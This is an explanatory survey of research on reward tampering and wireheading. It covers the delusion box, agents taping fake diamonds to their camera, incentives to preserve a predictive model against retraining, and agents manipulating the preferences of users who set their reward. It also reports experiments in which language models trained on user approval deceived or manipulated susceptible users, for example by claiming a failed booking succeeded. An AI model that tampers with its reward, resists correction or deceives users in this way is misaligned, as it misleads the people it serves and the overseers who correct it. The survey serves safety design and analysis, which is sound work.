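*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) introduced the delusion box, which every observation passes through on its way from the environment to the agent. Each action has two parts, one that acts on the environment and one that is a program for the box to run. The box initially passes observations on unchanged. A reinforcement learning agent, whose reward arrives as part of its observation, can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum.

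The agent first has to believe that such a box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to this, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p per step, because the reward is 1 whenever the box is real. Not using it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), which generously grants the agent full reward in any world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

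p > 1 / (2 − r).

An agent that honestly earns 0.5 switches by the time p passes 0.67, and one that honestly earns 0.9 switches by the time p passes 0.91. Being better at the task delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, because exploration can bring p as close to 1 as necessary.

Ring and Orseau made similar arguments about agents that pursue other things. One agent's goal is to see a certain result in its observations, and the goal loses half its value with each step of delay. If reaching the goal honestly takes 10 steps and three faked observations would satisfy it, the agent uses the box when p exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128. An agent that is rewarded for predicting its observations uses the box to feed itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that tries to learn as much as possible about its environment avoids using the box regularly, since faked observations teach it nothing. Ring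 and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. Hibbard objected that its utility function is very specialised, whereas people will want agents to do many other things.

Protecting the reward function doesn't stop an agent from using the delusion box, which lets it alter its own observations. Ring and Orseau note that even the Gödel machine, which rewrites its utility function only if the change scores well under the current one, would use the box.

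Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give general conditions under which manipulation always earns more reward than honest action. The conditions are that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that some manipulating action is available in every state and always yields 1, and that every honest action yields at most r on average, with r below 1. Manipulating forever then earns the highest possible total. An honest step loses at least 1 − r on average, and the agent can never recover this because no later reward exceeds 1. They also let two small language models grade their own work. On a summarisation task where the grade was the reward, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05.

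Most environments don't meet the condition that manipulation is available everywhere, because the agent has to go somewhere or do something first. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning agents, contains a gridworld where the agent must reach a particular tile before it can alter its sensors so that every reward reads as about 10¹⁶. Having to reach the tile first hardly matters when the gain is that large, but with smaller gains it could determine whether the agent tampers.

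### Diamonds taped to the lens

Everitt and colleagues model input tampering on a variant of the rocks-and-diamonds board. The agent sees only four cells, above and to the right of it. The reward function uses the same view and bases the reward on the number of diamonds in the most recent observation of the goal area. Visiting one tile adds a fake diamond to one of the visible cells, and visiting another adds a fake rock. They compare the fakes to little pictures taped to the camera lens, which stay in view wherever the agent goes. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all of them disappear.

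The agent receives the most reward by covering all four visible cells with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. If all four cells lie within the area, it gets a reward of 4 per step, compared with at most 1 from the board's one real diamond.

In the formal model, the agent and the reward function both receive an observation, Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Φₜ), rather than the state Sₜ itself. The parameter Φₜ describes how the features that matter to the task, such as the positions of diamonds, appear in the observation. Some variation in Φₜ is harmless, since the view also changes when the agent turns its head. Input tampering occurs when the agent pushes Φₜ outside the range that the designer intended. The definition refers to task features because tampering may leave the relation between the camera and the world as a whole unchanged. For example, a camera with a picture placed in front of it no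 longer shows where the diamonds are, even though it still records whatever is in front of it.

The diagram now contains the path

A₁ → Φ₂ → O₂ → R₂.

The agent's action affects how the world appears, which affects the observation that the reward function scores. By the path rule, a standard reinforcement learning agent may therefore have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs of its reward function (Claim 6 of Everitt and colleagues). This goal arises with the numbers in the board example.

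Scoring the future with the current reward function doesn't remove this path. On this board, the current function rewards diamonds in view, so it would give a reward of 4 for the taped ones now or later. A TI-considering agent would even protect that function while taping pictures to the lens.

Designers also have less opportunity to check for this kind of tampering. They can test a reward function on any input, because its input is a string of bits. The function that turns the world into an observation takes a state of the world as input, which is much harder to produce on demand.

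The agent has less incentive to tamper with its observations when it shares them with the reward function, because it also needs them to choose its actions. In the diagram, this is the path Oₜ → Aₜ → Rₜ₊₁, along which an informative observation leads to a better action and more reward. An agent that covers its whole view with fake diamonds can no longer see obstacles or find its way to the goal area except from memory. If the reward function had a separate camera, the agent could cover that camera with fake diamonds and keep its own sight.

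A shared data stream offers only partial protection against tampering. In the delusion box, the reinforcement learning agent can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of its observation intact, so it stays fully informed. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to falsify the observations themselves, which blinds them. On the taped board, the blindness is temporary, and the agent may know the route well enough that it matters little. In a more dangerous world, where the agent had to watch for threats to stay in operation, it could lose more from blindness than it gained from tampering.

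### Rewarding the whole history

An image of a taped diamond may be identical to an image of a real one, but the agent visited the tampering tile only in the first case. A history-based reward function can use this difference because it takes as input all the observations and actions so far: R(O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ, Aₜ; Θₜ).

According to Claim 7, a history-based reward function that avoids the input tampering problem exists if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task. A deterministic policy always takes the same action after the same history, so the function can check from the record whether each action was the one the policy prescribes. If the function gives a reward of 1 per step until the agent first departs from the policy, and 0 from then on, the agent gets the most reward by following the policy throughout, which performs the task. On the taped board, the function would keep rewarding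 the agent only if it took one step up, then stepped to the right, and then stopped. Going to the tampering tile would end all reward, whatever the camera showed afterwards. The argument fails for a policy that chooses at random, because the record doesn't determine whether the agent has followed it.

This function has little practical use because its designer must already know the right policy, and could more easily program the agent to follow it. A designer usually wants a reward function that recognises when the task is complete, so that the agent can find an efficient way to complete it. On the board, a designer could write a function that subtracts any diamond that appears just after a visit to the tampering tile. This works without specifying the route, but guards against only the kind of tampering the designer has thought of.

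The condition that a reliable policy exists is weak, but it rules out some cases. If the world is random or unknown, the observations must reveal something about the task. If someone had moved the diamond out of the agent's sight, no fixed sequence of steps would be sure to deliver it.

History-based rewards also can't prevent reward function tampering, because once the agent has installed a new function, the old one no longer determines its reward. The designer therefore has to combine history-based rewards with one of the earlier designs, such as a TI-ignoring agent that uses its current reward function to score complete predicted histories.

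### Rewarding beliefs about the world

Hibbard's model-based utility functions score what the agent believes about the world instead of what it currently sees. He illustrated this with his dogs, which were out of sight as he wrote. He was confident that they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged their happiness by his mental picture of them. He had inferred that picture from observations. But a faked observation of happy dogs would not make them happier, and he had reason to avoid anything that made his picture less accurate.

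An agent of this kind first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations. Its utility function then scores the state of that model. In Hibbard's example, the environment contains a variable that is either true or false. The variable keeps its value for four steps and is then redrawn at random, and the agent earns 1 for each correct guess of its next value. The agent's observation normally shows the variable, but the agent can write any value into the observation.

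The agent can discover that the variable and the observation are different things. If it falsifies the observation for a step or two and then stops, the observation returns to its earlier value. Something in the world must have kept that value, so the agent's model has to include it. The average utility per step is:

| What the guess has to match | Agent watches the variable | Agent falsifies the observation |
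|---|---|---|
| The observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| The variable in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The agent that watches is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 3.5/4 = 0.875. It can do better by writing its own guess into the observation if the utility function uses the observation. If the utility function instead uses the modelled variable, falsifying the observation leaves the agent guessing blindly. By Hibbard's proof on self-modification, the agent also would not replace this utility function with a laxer one.

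The agent must keep a record of its actions here too. Otherwise it would treat observations it wrote itself as information about the variable.

Hibbard presents two such examples and acknowledges that he has not proved the result for a broad class of agents. He also identifies an exception in deterministic environments, where an agent with an accurate model can predict everything, so its utility function gives it no reason to keep observing.

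A designer also has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard therefore proposes describing the relevant parts of the world in advance, such as a person's name, address and photographs, and matching the description to structures in the model once it exists. The description may match no structure, or several. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) answers the related objection that the agent needs an accurate model. Hibbard argues that an agent with a bad model will have much simpler accidents than wireheading, such as picking up a pistol to dry its hair. That is true if the model is bad in general, but a model could also be accurate about most things and wrong about the one variable that sets the reward.

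A utility function over states of the world can still favour delusion if it scores the wrong aspect of those states. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, formalised Hibbard's argument and found a counterexample. They treat any delusion the agent has as part of the state, so a utility function can assign to each state the reward that the deluded agent would receive in it. A state in which a delusion fixes the reward at 1 then has the highest possible utility, so the agent seeks the delusion even though its beliefs about the world are accurate. On the taped board, a function that scored the agent's belief about how many diamonds the *camera shows* would have the same fault.

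### When the predictive model changes

Everitt and colleagues formalise Hibbard's proposal with a *belief state* Bₜ, which summarises what the agent has learned from its history. It could be a probability for each possible state of the world or the internal state of a neural network. A *predictive model*, written here as Mₜ, turns actions and observations into belief states and predicts what will follow. The reward is R(Bₜ; Θ), so observations affect reward only through what the agent concludes from them.

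Two models can encode the same belief differently. Suppose the diamond is in the goal area in state 1 but not in state 2, and the agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1. The model M₁ might encode this belief as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model M₂ as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward is the first number in the pair, the agent gets 0.9 for delivering the diamond under M₁. Under M₂ it gets only 0.1 for the same belief, and could raise its reward to 0.9 by taking the diamond out again. The agent becomes time-inconsistent even though the world and the reward function are unchanged, because the function no longer matches the way its beliefs are encoded. Either tampering or ordinary further training could change the encoding in this way.

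As with a changing reward function, the agent's incentives depend on how it predicts its later choices. A TI-considering agent foresees that decision-maker 2 will use M₂. Its diagram contains the path

A₁ → M₂ → A₂ → B₃ → R₃,

where decision-maker 1 computes both the belief B₃ and the reward R₃ with its own model, M₁. In the example, it expects that a switch to M₂ will lead to the diamond leaving the goal area, which lowers its score, so it gains by preventing the switch. This gives Claim 8, that a TI-considering agent with belief-based rewards may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. The claim assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is private, as the reward function had to be for Claim 2.

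This incentive could lead an agent to resist training that would improve its predictions. An agent that also takes changes to its reward function into account could accept M₂, as long as someone adjusted the reward function to match, in this case by making it reward the second number in the pair.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if M₁ will guide all its later actions, so the link from M₂ to A₂ through the later agent's beliefs disappears. A second link could remain because a trained model contains information about the world, and an agent that expected to consult M₂ might influence its training to learn more from it. The designer can remove this second link by having the agent plan as if it will never consult later models. No path then leads from A₁ through M₂ to a reward that counts in the plan. Therefore, if the reward function is fixed and the predictive model is private, a TI-ignoring agent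 with belief-based rewards has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model (Claim 9).

Like its indifference to corrections, this indifference has a drawback. The TI-ignoring agent does nothing to prevent a harmful change of encoding, and after the switch to M₂ it would take the diamond out. Whoever retrains the model has to make sure the reward function can still read it.

### What the beliefs must contain

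Claim 9 solves the input tampering problem only if the reward function can tell from the agent's beliefs whether the task is complete. This first requires the model to understand what tampering does. On the taped board, suppose that all four visible cells lie in the goal area and compare two plans by reward per step:

| Plan | Reward for the latest observation | Reward for beliefs, if the model knows the fakes are fake | Reward for beliefs, if the model takes them for real |
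|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the real diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tape up four fakes and go to the goal area | 4 | 0 | 4 |

An agent that mistakes the fakes for real diamonds would tape up its camera believing that it was gaining diamonds. Everitt and colleagues argue that training a model to predict observations encourages it to track the real diamonds on this board. The view starts out clear, and the agent can clear it again by trying to add a fifth fake, after which its observations depend on where the real diamonds are. If the tape were permanent, no later observation would depend on the diamonds' positions, and training on predictions alone would not encourage the model to remember them.

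A belief state can't contain information that is missing from the history it summarises, so the observations must sometimes reveal progress on the task. The reward function can encourage the agent to obtain such observations by giving reward only when the agent's beliefs clearly show that the task is complete.

The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can game it by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. Everitt and colleagues expect a stable relation between states of the world and belief states, because a TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to alter its predictive model. That relation makes the beliefs interpretable in principle, but they may still be hard to interpret in practice if they are the internal state of a neural network. Everitt and colleagues leave to future experiments whether training can make beliefs transparent,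 and whether history-based or belief-based reward functions are easier to design. A history-based function can capture any task that a belief-based one can, but the belief state is a much shorter input.

### The combined design

Everitt and colleagues combine belief-based rewards with the TI-ignoring current-reward-function agent. The algorithm is the earlier TI-ignoring one with beliefs in place of states. At step k, the agent uses its current model to predict the expected sum R(Bₖ₊₁; θ) + … + R(Bₘ; θ) under a policy, and values the policy at that sum. On a board with a user, parameter cells and tampering tiles, this agent would have no reason to avoid the user, flip a parameter for its own sake or tape pictures to its lens.

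The support for these three conclusions differs. For the reward function and the predictive model, the diagram contains no path that could make influence an instrumental goal. For the observations, a path remains:

A₁ → Φ₂ → O₂ → B₂ → R₂.

The agent can still affect how the world appears, and appearances still shape its beliefs. The graph therefore can't rule out input tampering. The case against it depends on the particular model, as in the table above, where tampering gains nothing because the agent knows that the diamonds are fake. Everitt and colleagues conclude that reward tampering is not an instrumental goal for the combined agent "under reasonable assumptions", which together amount to the following:

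| Assumption | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions | The agent changes its function to influence others who can read it |
| The same holds for the predictive model and the beliefs | The agent changes its model to influence others who can read it |
| The score for a future moment depends on beliefs about the world at that moment, and not on the reward function in force then | The agent causes or prevents updates because they score points |
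| The agent plans as if its present function and model will guide all its later actions, and as if it will not consult later models | The agent protects or manipulates its function or model |
| The predictive model tracks the task, and observations sometimes reveal progress | The agent's beliefs are wrong or silent about the task |
| The reward function reads the beliefs correctly and scores the right aspect of them | The agent seeks beliefs that score well without doing the task |
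| Time runs in discrete steps, the agent has well-defined actions and observations, and the intended task is fixed | The analysis may not apply |
| The agent's only objective is reward | The agent tampers for some other purpose |

A designer can secure the third and fourth assumptions by choosing what the agent computes. The others depend partly on the world or on how well training goes. Everitt and colleagues expect some assumptions, including the privacy ones, to hold only partly in many settings. Even if all the assumptions hold, the agent may tamper as a side effect of pursuing its task, and the designer still has to find a reward function that describes the task correctly.

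## Influencing the person whose judgments set the reward

A designer can choose how an agent plans around its reward function and predictive model, because both are parts of the agent. The opinions, moods and wishes of the person who rates the agent, corrects it or clicks on its recommendations are instead part of the world it acts on, and they also shape its future reward function. The agent may therefore have an incentive to influence that person even if it has none to change its own code.

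### Three routes through the person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a user, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later asks it to forget that instruction and order fast food. Depending on its reward function, the assistant could gain by influencing Alice in three ways.

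It could persuade her not to update the reward function. If the function counts healthy meals, accepting the new request costs the assistant reward, so it gains by talking her out of it:

A₁ → Alice's request → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R(S₃; Θ₁).

This is the preservation incentive of the TI-considering agent, with persuasion instead of a detour around the user.

It could also change what Alice wants. Suppose its reward comes from her ratings. The assistant may learn that soothing her worries about her health leads to higher ratings than encouraging better habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied with her fast food, and the assistant earns more because her new wishes are easier to meet:

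A₁ → Alice's wishes → Θ₂ → R₂.

Finally, the assistant could leave the reward function unchanged and bring about states of Alice that the function scores highly. If the assistant earns a point whenever Alice reports feeling healthy, hiding a worrying test result may earn as much as improving her diet. The action affects the reward by changing the state of the world (A₁ → S₂ → R₂), as in any legitimate way of earning reward.

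The designs differ in which of these routes they block. The design in the last row of the table scores the agent without counting its influence on chosen variables.

| Design | Persuading the user not to update | Changing what the user wants | Producing user states that score highly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | Open | Open | Open |
| TI-considering agent | Open | Open | Open |
| TI-ignoring agent | Closed | Partly closed | Open |
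| Uninfluenceable learning | Closed | Partly closed | Open |
| Path-specific objective covering the user's state | Closed | Closed | Closed |

A route is "closed" if the agent has nothing to gain by using it, though the agent may still influence the user by accident. A TI-considering agent can gain by changing Alice's wishes, because a user who shares its goal will not correct it. A TI-ignoring agent gains nothing by changing them, because it leaves corrections out of its plans. A learning agent may still press Alice for information. None of the first four designs closes the last route, because they determine which function scores future outcomes but not what that function rewards.

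The two entries are "partly closed" because Claim 3 and its counterparts for learning agents assume that the reward function is private. That can be true of a function stored in a computer, but not of a person's wishes, because she acts on them herself.

Carroll and colleagues give an example that they admit is implausible. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three. Under Charlie's current preferences, drinking one unit scores −1 and drinking two scores 0. An assistant that scores the future by those preferences will therefore make him anxious, because he will then drink two. Charlie, now anxious and still short of his new target, rates the result at −5.

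### A model in which preferences change

The analysis of the learning agents assumes a single intended reward function, Θ⋆, that never changes. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. Their *Dynamic Reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP) adds to an ordinary decision process a set of possible parameters θ, each with a reward function R_θ. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next state and the next θ, so an action can change both the world and how the person judges it.

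θ is the person's *cognitive state*, which covers anything that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ is the reward function that the best available reward-learning method would produce if it learned from the person in that state. It reflects biases and passing moods because no current method can separate them cleanly from preferences.

As with the implemented reward function, including θ in the state gives an ordinary decision process, but it doesn't settle which θ to use to score each step. A designer makes that choice by picking a utility function U(ξ) over whole trajectories ξ. The choice is easy if one policy is optimal under every θ the person could reach. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous*.

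In the formal analysis, a policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, compared with a policy that does nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person.

This definition is wider than that of an instrumental goal. A theorem in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) extends the path rule to intentions, so an agent can intentionally cause only outcomes that lie on such a path. If an agent earns reward only for acting as randomly as possible, and its random actions happen to unsettle the user, the agent does not intend that effect, because the user's state lies on no path to reward. Carroll and colleagues still say there is an incentive for influence, because successful optimisation reliably changes the person. Since the path rule identifies only what an agent would work to bring about,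 their definition is more useful to a designer who cares about what happens to people.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, at each step a system can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob gives −100 to a step that exposes him, while influenced Bob gives it 100. A second example with the same mathematical structure gives doing nothing a value of 10 from the natural state and −100 from the influenced one.

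If Bob's cognitive state at each step scores that step, the system's objective is the *real-time reward*, R_θ₀ + R_θ₁ + R_θ₂ + …, where each term scores what happened at its own step. The totals for the two obvious policies are:

| Steps | Always influence Bob | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing Bob earns a reward of −100 on the first step because natural Bob is still the judge. From the second step on, influenced Bob is the judge and each exposure earns 100. The total over three steps is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and for any horizon longer than two steps the optimal system always influences him.

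Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for deterministic problems with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the long-run average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, then influence is optimal whenever the horizon is long enough, because the lasting gain eventually outweighs any initial loss of reward.

Carroll and colleagues argue that a higher total real-time reward does not show that Bob is better off, because that inference treats scores from two different selves as amounts on one scale. If natural Bob knew how the system used his scores, he could rate exposure at −10,000 to protect himself. Influenced Bob could raise his own score in return, and the objective would provide no way to resolve the conflict.

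They also construct a case in which the system acts against the preference of both selves. One self gives a reward of 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, while the other gives 25 and 20, so both prefer inaction. But over three steps inaction earns 15, whereas influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system therefore pushes the person towards the self that gives larger rewards.

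Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences removes the incentive to convert him. Natural Bob gives −100 to every exposure, including those that happen after Bob has changed his mind, so a system that uses Natural Bob's scores throughout leaves him alone.

The same rule goes wrong if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. His initial reward function gives 100 to exposure and −100 to doing nothing, so the system keeps exposing him. If he returned to his natural state and no longer wanted this, the system would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Periodically relearning his preferences may not help, because Bob will ask for more exposure while he is still influenced by it.

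Their more realistic case is a therapy chatbot that first learns a user's preferences and then trains on long simulated conversations. If the user initially endorses unhealthy thought patterns, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgment counts and test them on several small examples, including one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In that example, the greatest ambition of a character named Derek is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. An assistant can motivate him to become a poet, after which he dislikes the life and scores it at −10 per step. The table gives the optimal behaviour, assuming that Bob starts in his natural state and Derek starts as an ambitious non-poet.

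| Objective | What scores each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's judgment at that step | Influence | Do nothing |
| Final reward | The person's judgment at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's judgment at the start | Do nothing | Influence |
| Natural shifts reward | The judgments the person would have had without the system | Do nothing | Influence |
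| Constrained real-time reward | The judgment at that step, but the system may not change how judgments evolve | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The current judgment, looking only one step ahead | Do nothing | Influence |
| Privileged reward | One judgment that the designer selects as correct | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection |
| ParetoUD | Every judgment the person could come to have | Do nothing | Do nothing |

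Final reward is based on the idea that people judge best in retrospect, but it gives the system the most freedom to influence the person judging. Even with a single step, exposing Bob is optimal, because he judges the outcome after he has been converted. Carroll and colleagues see a similar structure in the usual way of training language models on human feedback, where raters compare responses after reading them. A model can then gain from flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information, as long as this sways the rater before they choose.

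Initial reward fails differently for Derek than for an already converted Bob. It drives Derek away from his preferences instead of locking them in, because the agent can only satisfy his ambition by making him a poet who hates poetry. An agent can thus change someone's wishes even when the change is of no use to it.

The natural-shifts reward avoids some lock-in by allowing for the ways people change on their own. It fails for Derek because he would have remained ambitious without the assistant. It also rules out helping people change for the better faster than they would alone, which may be the purpose of a tutor or a therapy program.

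Constrained real-time reward rules out influence by definition, so in most of the examples the only optimal policy is to do nothing. A myopic system cannot plan to persuade someone over a long period, but it can still influence them in ways that earn immediate reward. For example, clickbait gets a click today but erodes the user's trust. The next section covers feedback on single actions in more detail.

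Privileged reward works if the designer picks the right judgment, but picking it is the original problem. Natural Bob seems the obvious choice for Bob. Another example with the same mathematical structure involves Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer that can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana gives a nudge −100, and energised Diana gives it 100. Many people would side with energised Diana, though others would call the nudges paternalistic. A rule that depends only on the numbers cannot both leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, because the numbers are the same in both cases. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the structure of a problem may not determine the right behaviour, and that designers need information about which changes are legitimate.

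ParetoUD avoids that question (UD stands for unambiguous desirability). It admits only policies that every reachable judgment rates at least as highly as doing nothing:

the expected total of R_θ under π ≥ the expected total of R_θ under inaction, for every θ.

Among the admissible policies, ParetoUD selects one that no other improves on by one judgment without doing worse by another. Suppose Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Once in either career, Taylor would prefer it to the other, but every version of Taylor agrees that remaining undecided is worst. ParetoUD lets the system encourage either career. For Bob, only inaction qualifies, because natural Bob objects to every exposure. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be of much use.

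### How the objectives match the agent designs

Real-time reward has the same form as the standard agent's objective, with the person's judgment in place of the implemented reward function. The match is exact only if the reward function implemented at each step records what the person thinks at that step. Recommender systems that learn from immediate clicks come close to this, though clicks are a biased record of what people think.

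Carroll and colleagues place the TI-ignoring agent under initial reward, but this match is looser. They note in an appendix that the two agree closely only if the system replans at every step using the person's current preferences. A TI-ignoring agent does this, whereas an agent that maximises initial reward keeps the preferences from the start of the episode.

The difference matters when something other than the system changes Bob's mind. Suppose the system started with a converted Bob and he returns to his natural state by chance. The initial-reward agent converts him again, while a TI-ignoring agent whose function follows his current preferences leaves him alone. If a friend instead converts a natural Bob, the initial-reward agent does nothing and Bob recovers, but the TI-ignoring agent adopts his new preferences and keeps exposing him. Re-planning therefore makes the agent accept changes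 in the person's preferences, whether they are good or bad.

None of the eight objectives represents the TI-considering agent, because each of its successive decision-makers has its own objective. If Bob is natural, the agent would protect him from conversion, because a converted Bob's reward function would lead it to expose him later. If he is already converted, it would have a reason to keep him that way.

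The counterfactual agent resembles natural shifts reward, with doing nothing as its safe policy. If Bob starts out converted, the result depends on when the comparison begins. If the agent predicts only once, at the start, how his judgment would evolve without the system, it exposes him on the first step and then stops, because he would have recovered by the second. If it makes a new prediction at every step, Bob is still converted each time, so it keeps exposing him indefinitely.

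### Language models trained on users' approval

These examples are a few steps long, and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers in them by hand. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models learn to influence users when training rewards approval. They used reinforcement learning with simulated users who gave positive or negative feedback on conversations. The conversations resembled ordinary uses, such as therapy-like chat, help with bookings and questions about politics.

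The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get better feedback. In the booking setting, a model could win approval by claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. In the therapy-like setting, it could do so by encouraging a user's harmful habit.

Williams and colleagues then varied how many users were susceptible. Even when only 2% were, the models learned to recognise and manipulate these users while behaving appropriately with the rest. If the conversation reveals who is susceptible, a system that maximises feedback can gain by manipulating those users without losing feedback from the others. Such targeting is also hard to detect. If a model manipulated every susceptible user and nobody else, a random sample of 100 conversations would contain no manipulation about 13% of the time, since 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

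Mixing ordinary safety training into the process helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation. The same was true of using a second language model to filter out problematic conversations before the first model learned from them. A filter removes the reward only for manipulation it can recognise, so training still rewards whatever it misses. Because the users were simulated, the experiments show that training can find ways to manipulate susceptible users, but not how common such users are or how real people would respond.

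In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its deployed GPT-4o model noticeably more flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It judged that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The case suggests that rewarding approval may push a model towards winning it, but it was not a controlled experiment, since OpenAI had made several changes at once. It also does not show a model targeting particular users.

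### Removing the reward for influence along one path

A designer can remove any reward the agent would get from influencing the judge, instead of choosing the right judge. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs may be an example, because it may be inappropriate for a designer to rank them. The reward function may be another, since a modified function might no longer punish the agent for modifying it.

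They divide the state at each step into a robust part, Sₜ, and a delicate part, Zₜ. The agent is free to pursue reward through Sₜ. To judge an action, it follows these steps:

1. It picks a default action or policy that does not depend on the action under consideration.
2. It predicts how the delicate state would evolve under that default.
3. It predicts the total reward of the action under consideration, with the delicate state set to the values from step 2.
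4. It chooses the action with the highest total.

The score of action a is the total reward U(π, Z_ā, a), where π is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards and Z_ā is the delicate state that the default action ā would have produced.

In the model the agent optimises, setting Z to its default values removes every arrow to later values of Z from the agent's actions and from the robust state. No directed path then leads from an action through Z to a reward, so by the path rule the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z. Its actions may still affect Z in the real world as a side effect.

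In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues describe a path-specific score for a recommender's posts, which is the number of clicks a post would get from a user with the opinions that a different post would have produced. Suppose a user would click on a political post with probability 0.6 once it had polarised him, but with probability 0.4 if he had the opinions that an apolitical post would leave him with. He would click on the apolitical post with probability 0.5. A standard recommender shows the political post. With the apolitical post as the default, the political post's path-specific score is 0.4, so a recommender that maximises this score shows the apolitical post.

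Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path would give 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push the person into a river. The person's position is the delicate state. A standard agent pushes the person and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long path.

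The agent still responds to changes it did not seek, so if the person is already in the river, it takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues tested an agent that acts at random one time in ten, and so sometimes pushes the person by accident. It earned 1.43 on average, or 0.9 after a penalty of 11 for each push. The standard agent would score 10 − 11 = −1 on the same measure. A designer could have included this penalty in the original reward, but only because the example is simple enough to specify what is wrong with pushing.

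Several earlier designs are special cases of this approach. An agent that scores the future with its current reward function in effect treats that function as delicate and holds it at its present value. The counterfactual agent instead sets it to the value it would have had under a safe policy.

The full method goes further by replacing the delicate state everywhere in the prediction, including where it affects the rest of the world. Carroll and colleagues group it with natural shifts reward, which replaces only the judgment that scores each step, but the two methods lead to different behavior in the example of Charlie and his water. Under natural shifts reward, the assistant scores Charlie by his original target but predicts that fear will make him drink more, so it still frightens him. If his wishes count as delicate, the path-specific assistant predicts his drinking as if his target were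 unchanged, so it gains nothing by frightening him.

This protection does not help Derek in the same way. Becoming a poet changes his career, which a designer might well leave in the robust part of the state. The agent could then push him into poetry to satisfy his present ambition and give no weight to the unhappiness that follows, because that unhappiness is a side effect on the delicate part. The protection therefore depends on which parts of the state the designer treats as delicate.

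### When removing the incentive is not enough

Path-specific objectives protect people only if their delicate state is *stable*, meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people are already subject to influences in many directions. But they know of no general way to prove stability, and they note that earlier proposals for addressing reward tampering relied on stability without acknowledging it.

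Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender earned a point per click. Users who clicked became more loyal and returned more often, and all users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. They treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, because in their view a service may earn loyalty by being good but should not try to change users' tastes.

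The population of recommenders trained by gradient descent, with the best ones periodically replacing the worst. The path-specific version changed how this selection scored them, in one of three ways:

- it held preferences at their initial values;
- it simulated how preferences would have evolved under random recommendations;
- it assumed that each user's favourite topic would become slightly more of a favourite at every step.

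All three versions reduced the drift in preferences over 100 runs, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. The simulated baseline did slightly better than the other two. As intended, none of them changed how fast loyalty shifted.

Preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users in this simulation always come to like what they see. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people their favourite topics, so it changes their tastes faster than a random one, whether or not this increases its reward. Another method, which moved recommenders between groups of users at every step, reduced drift at first but increased it later because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

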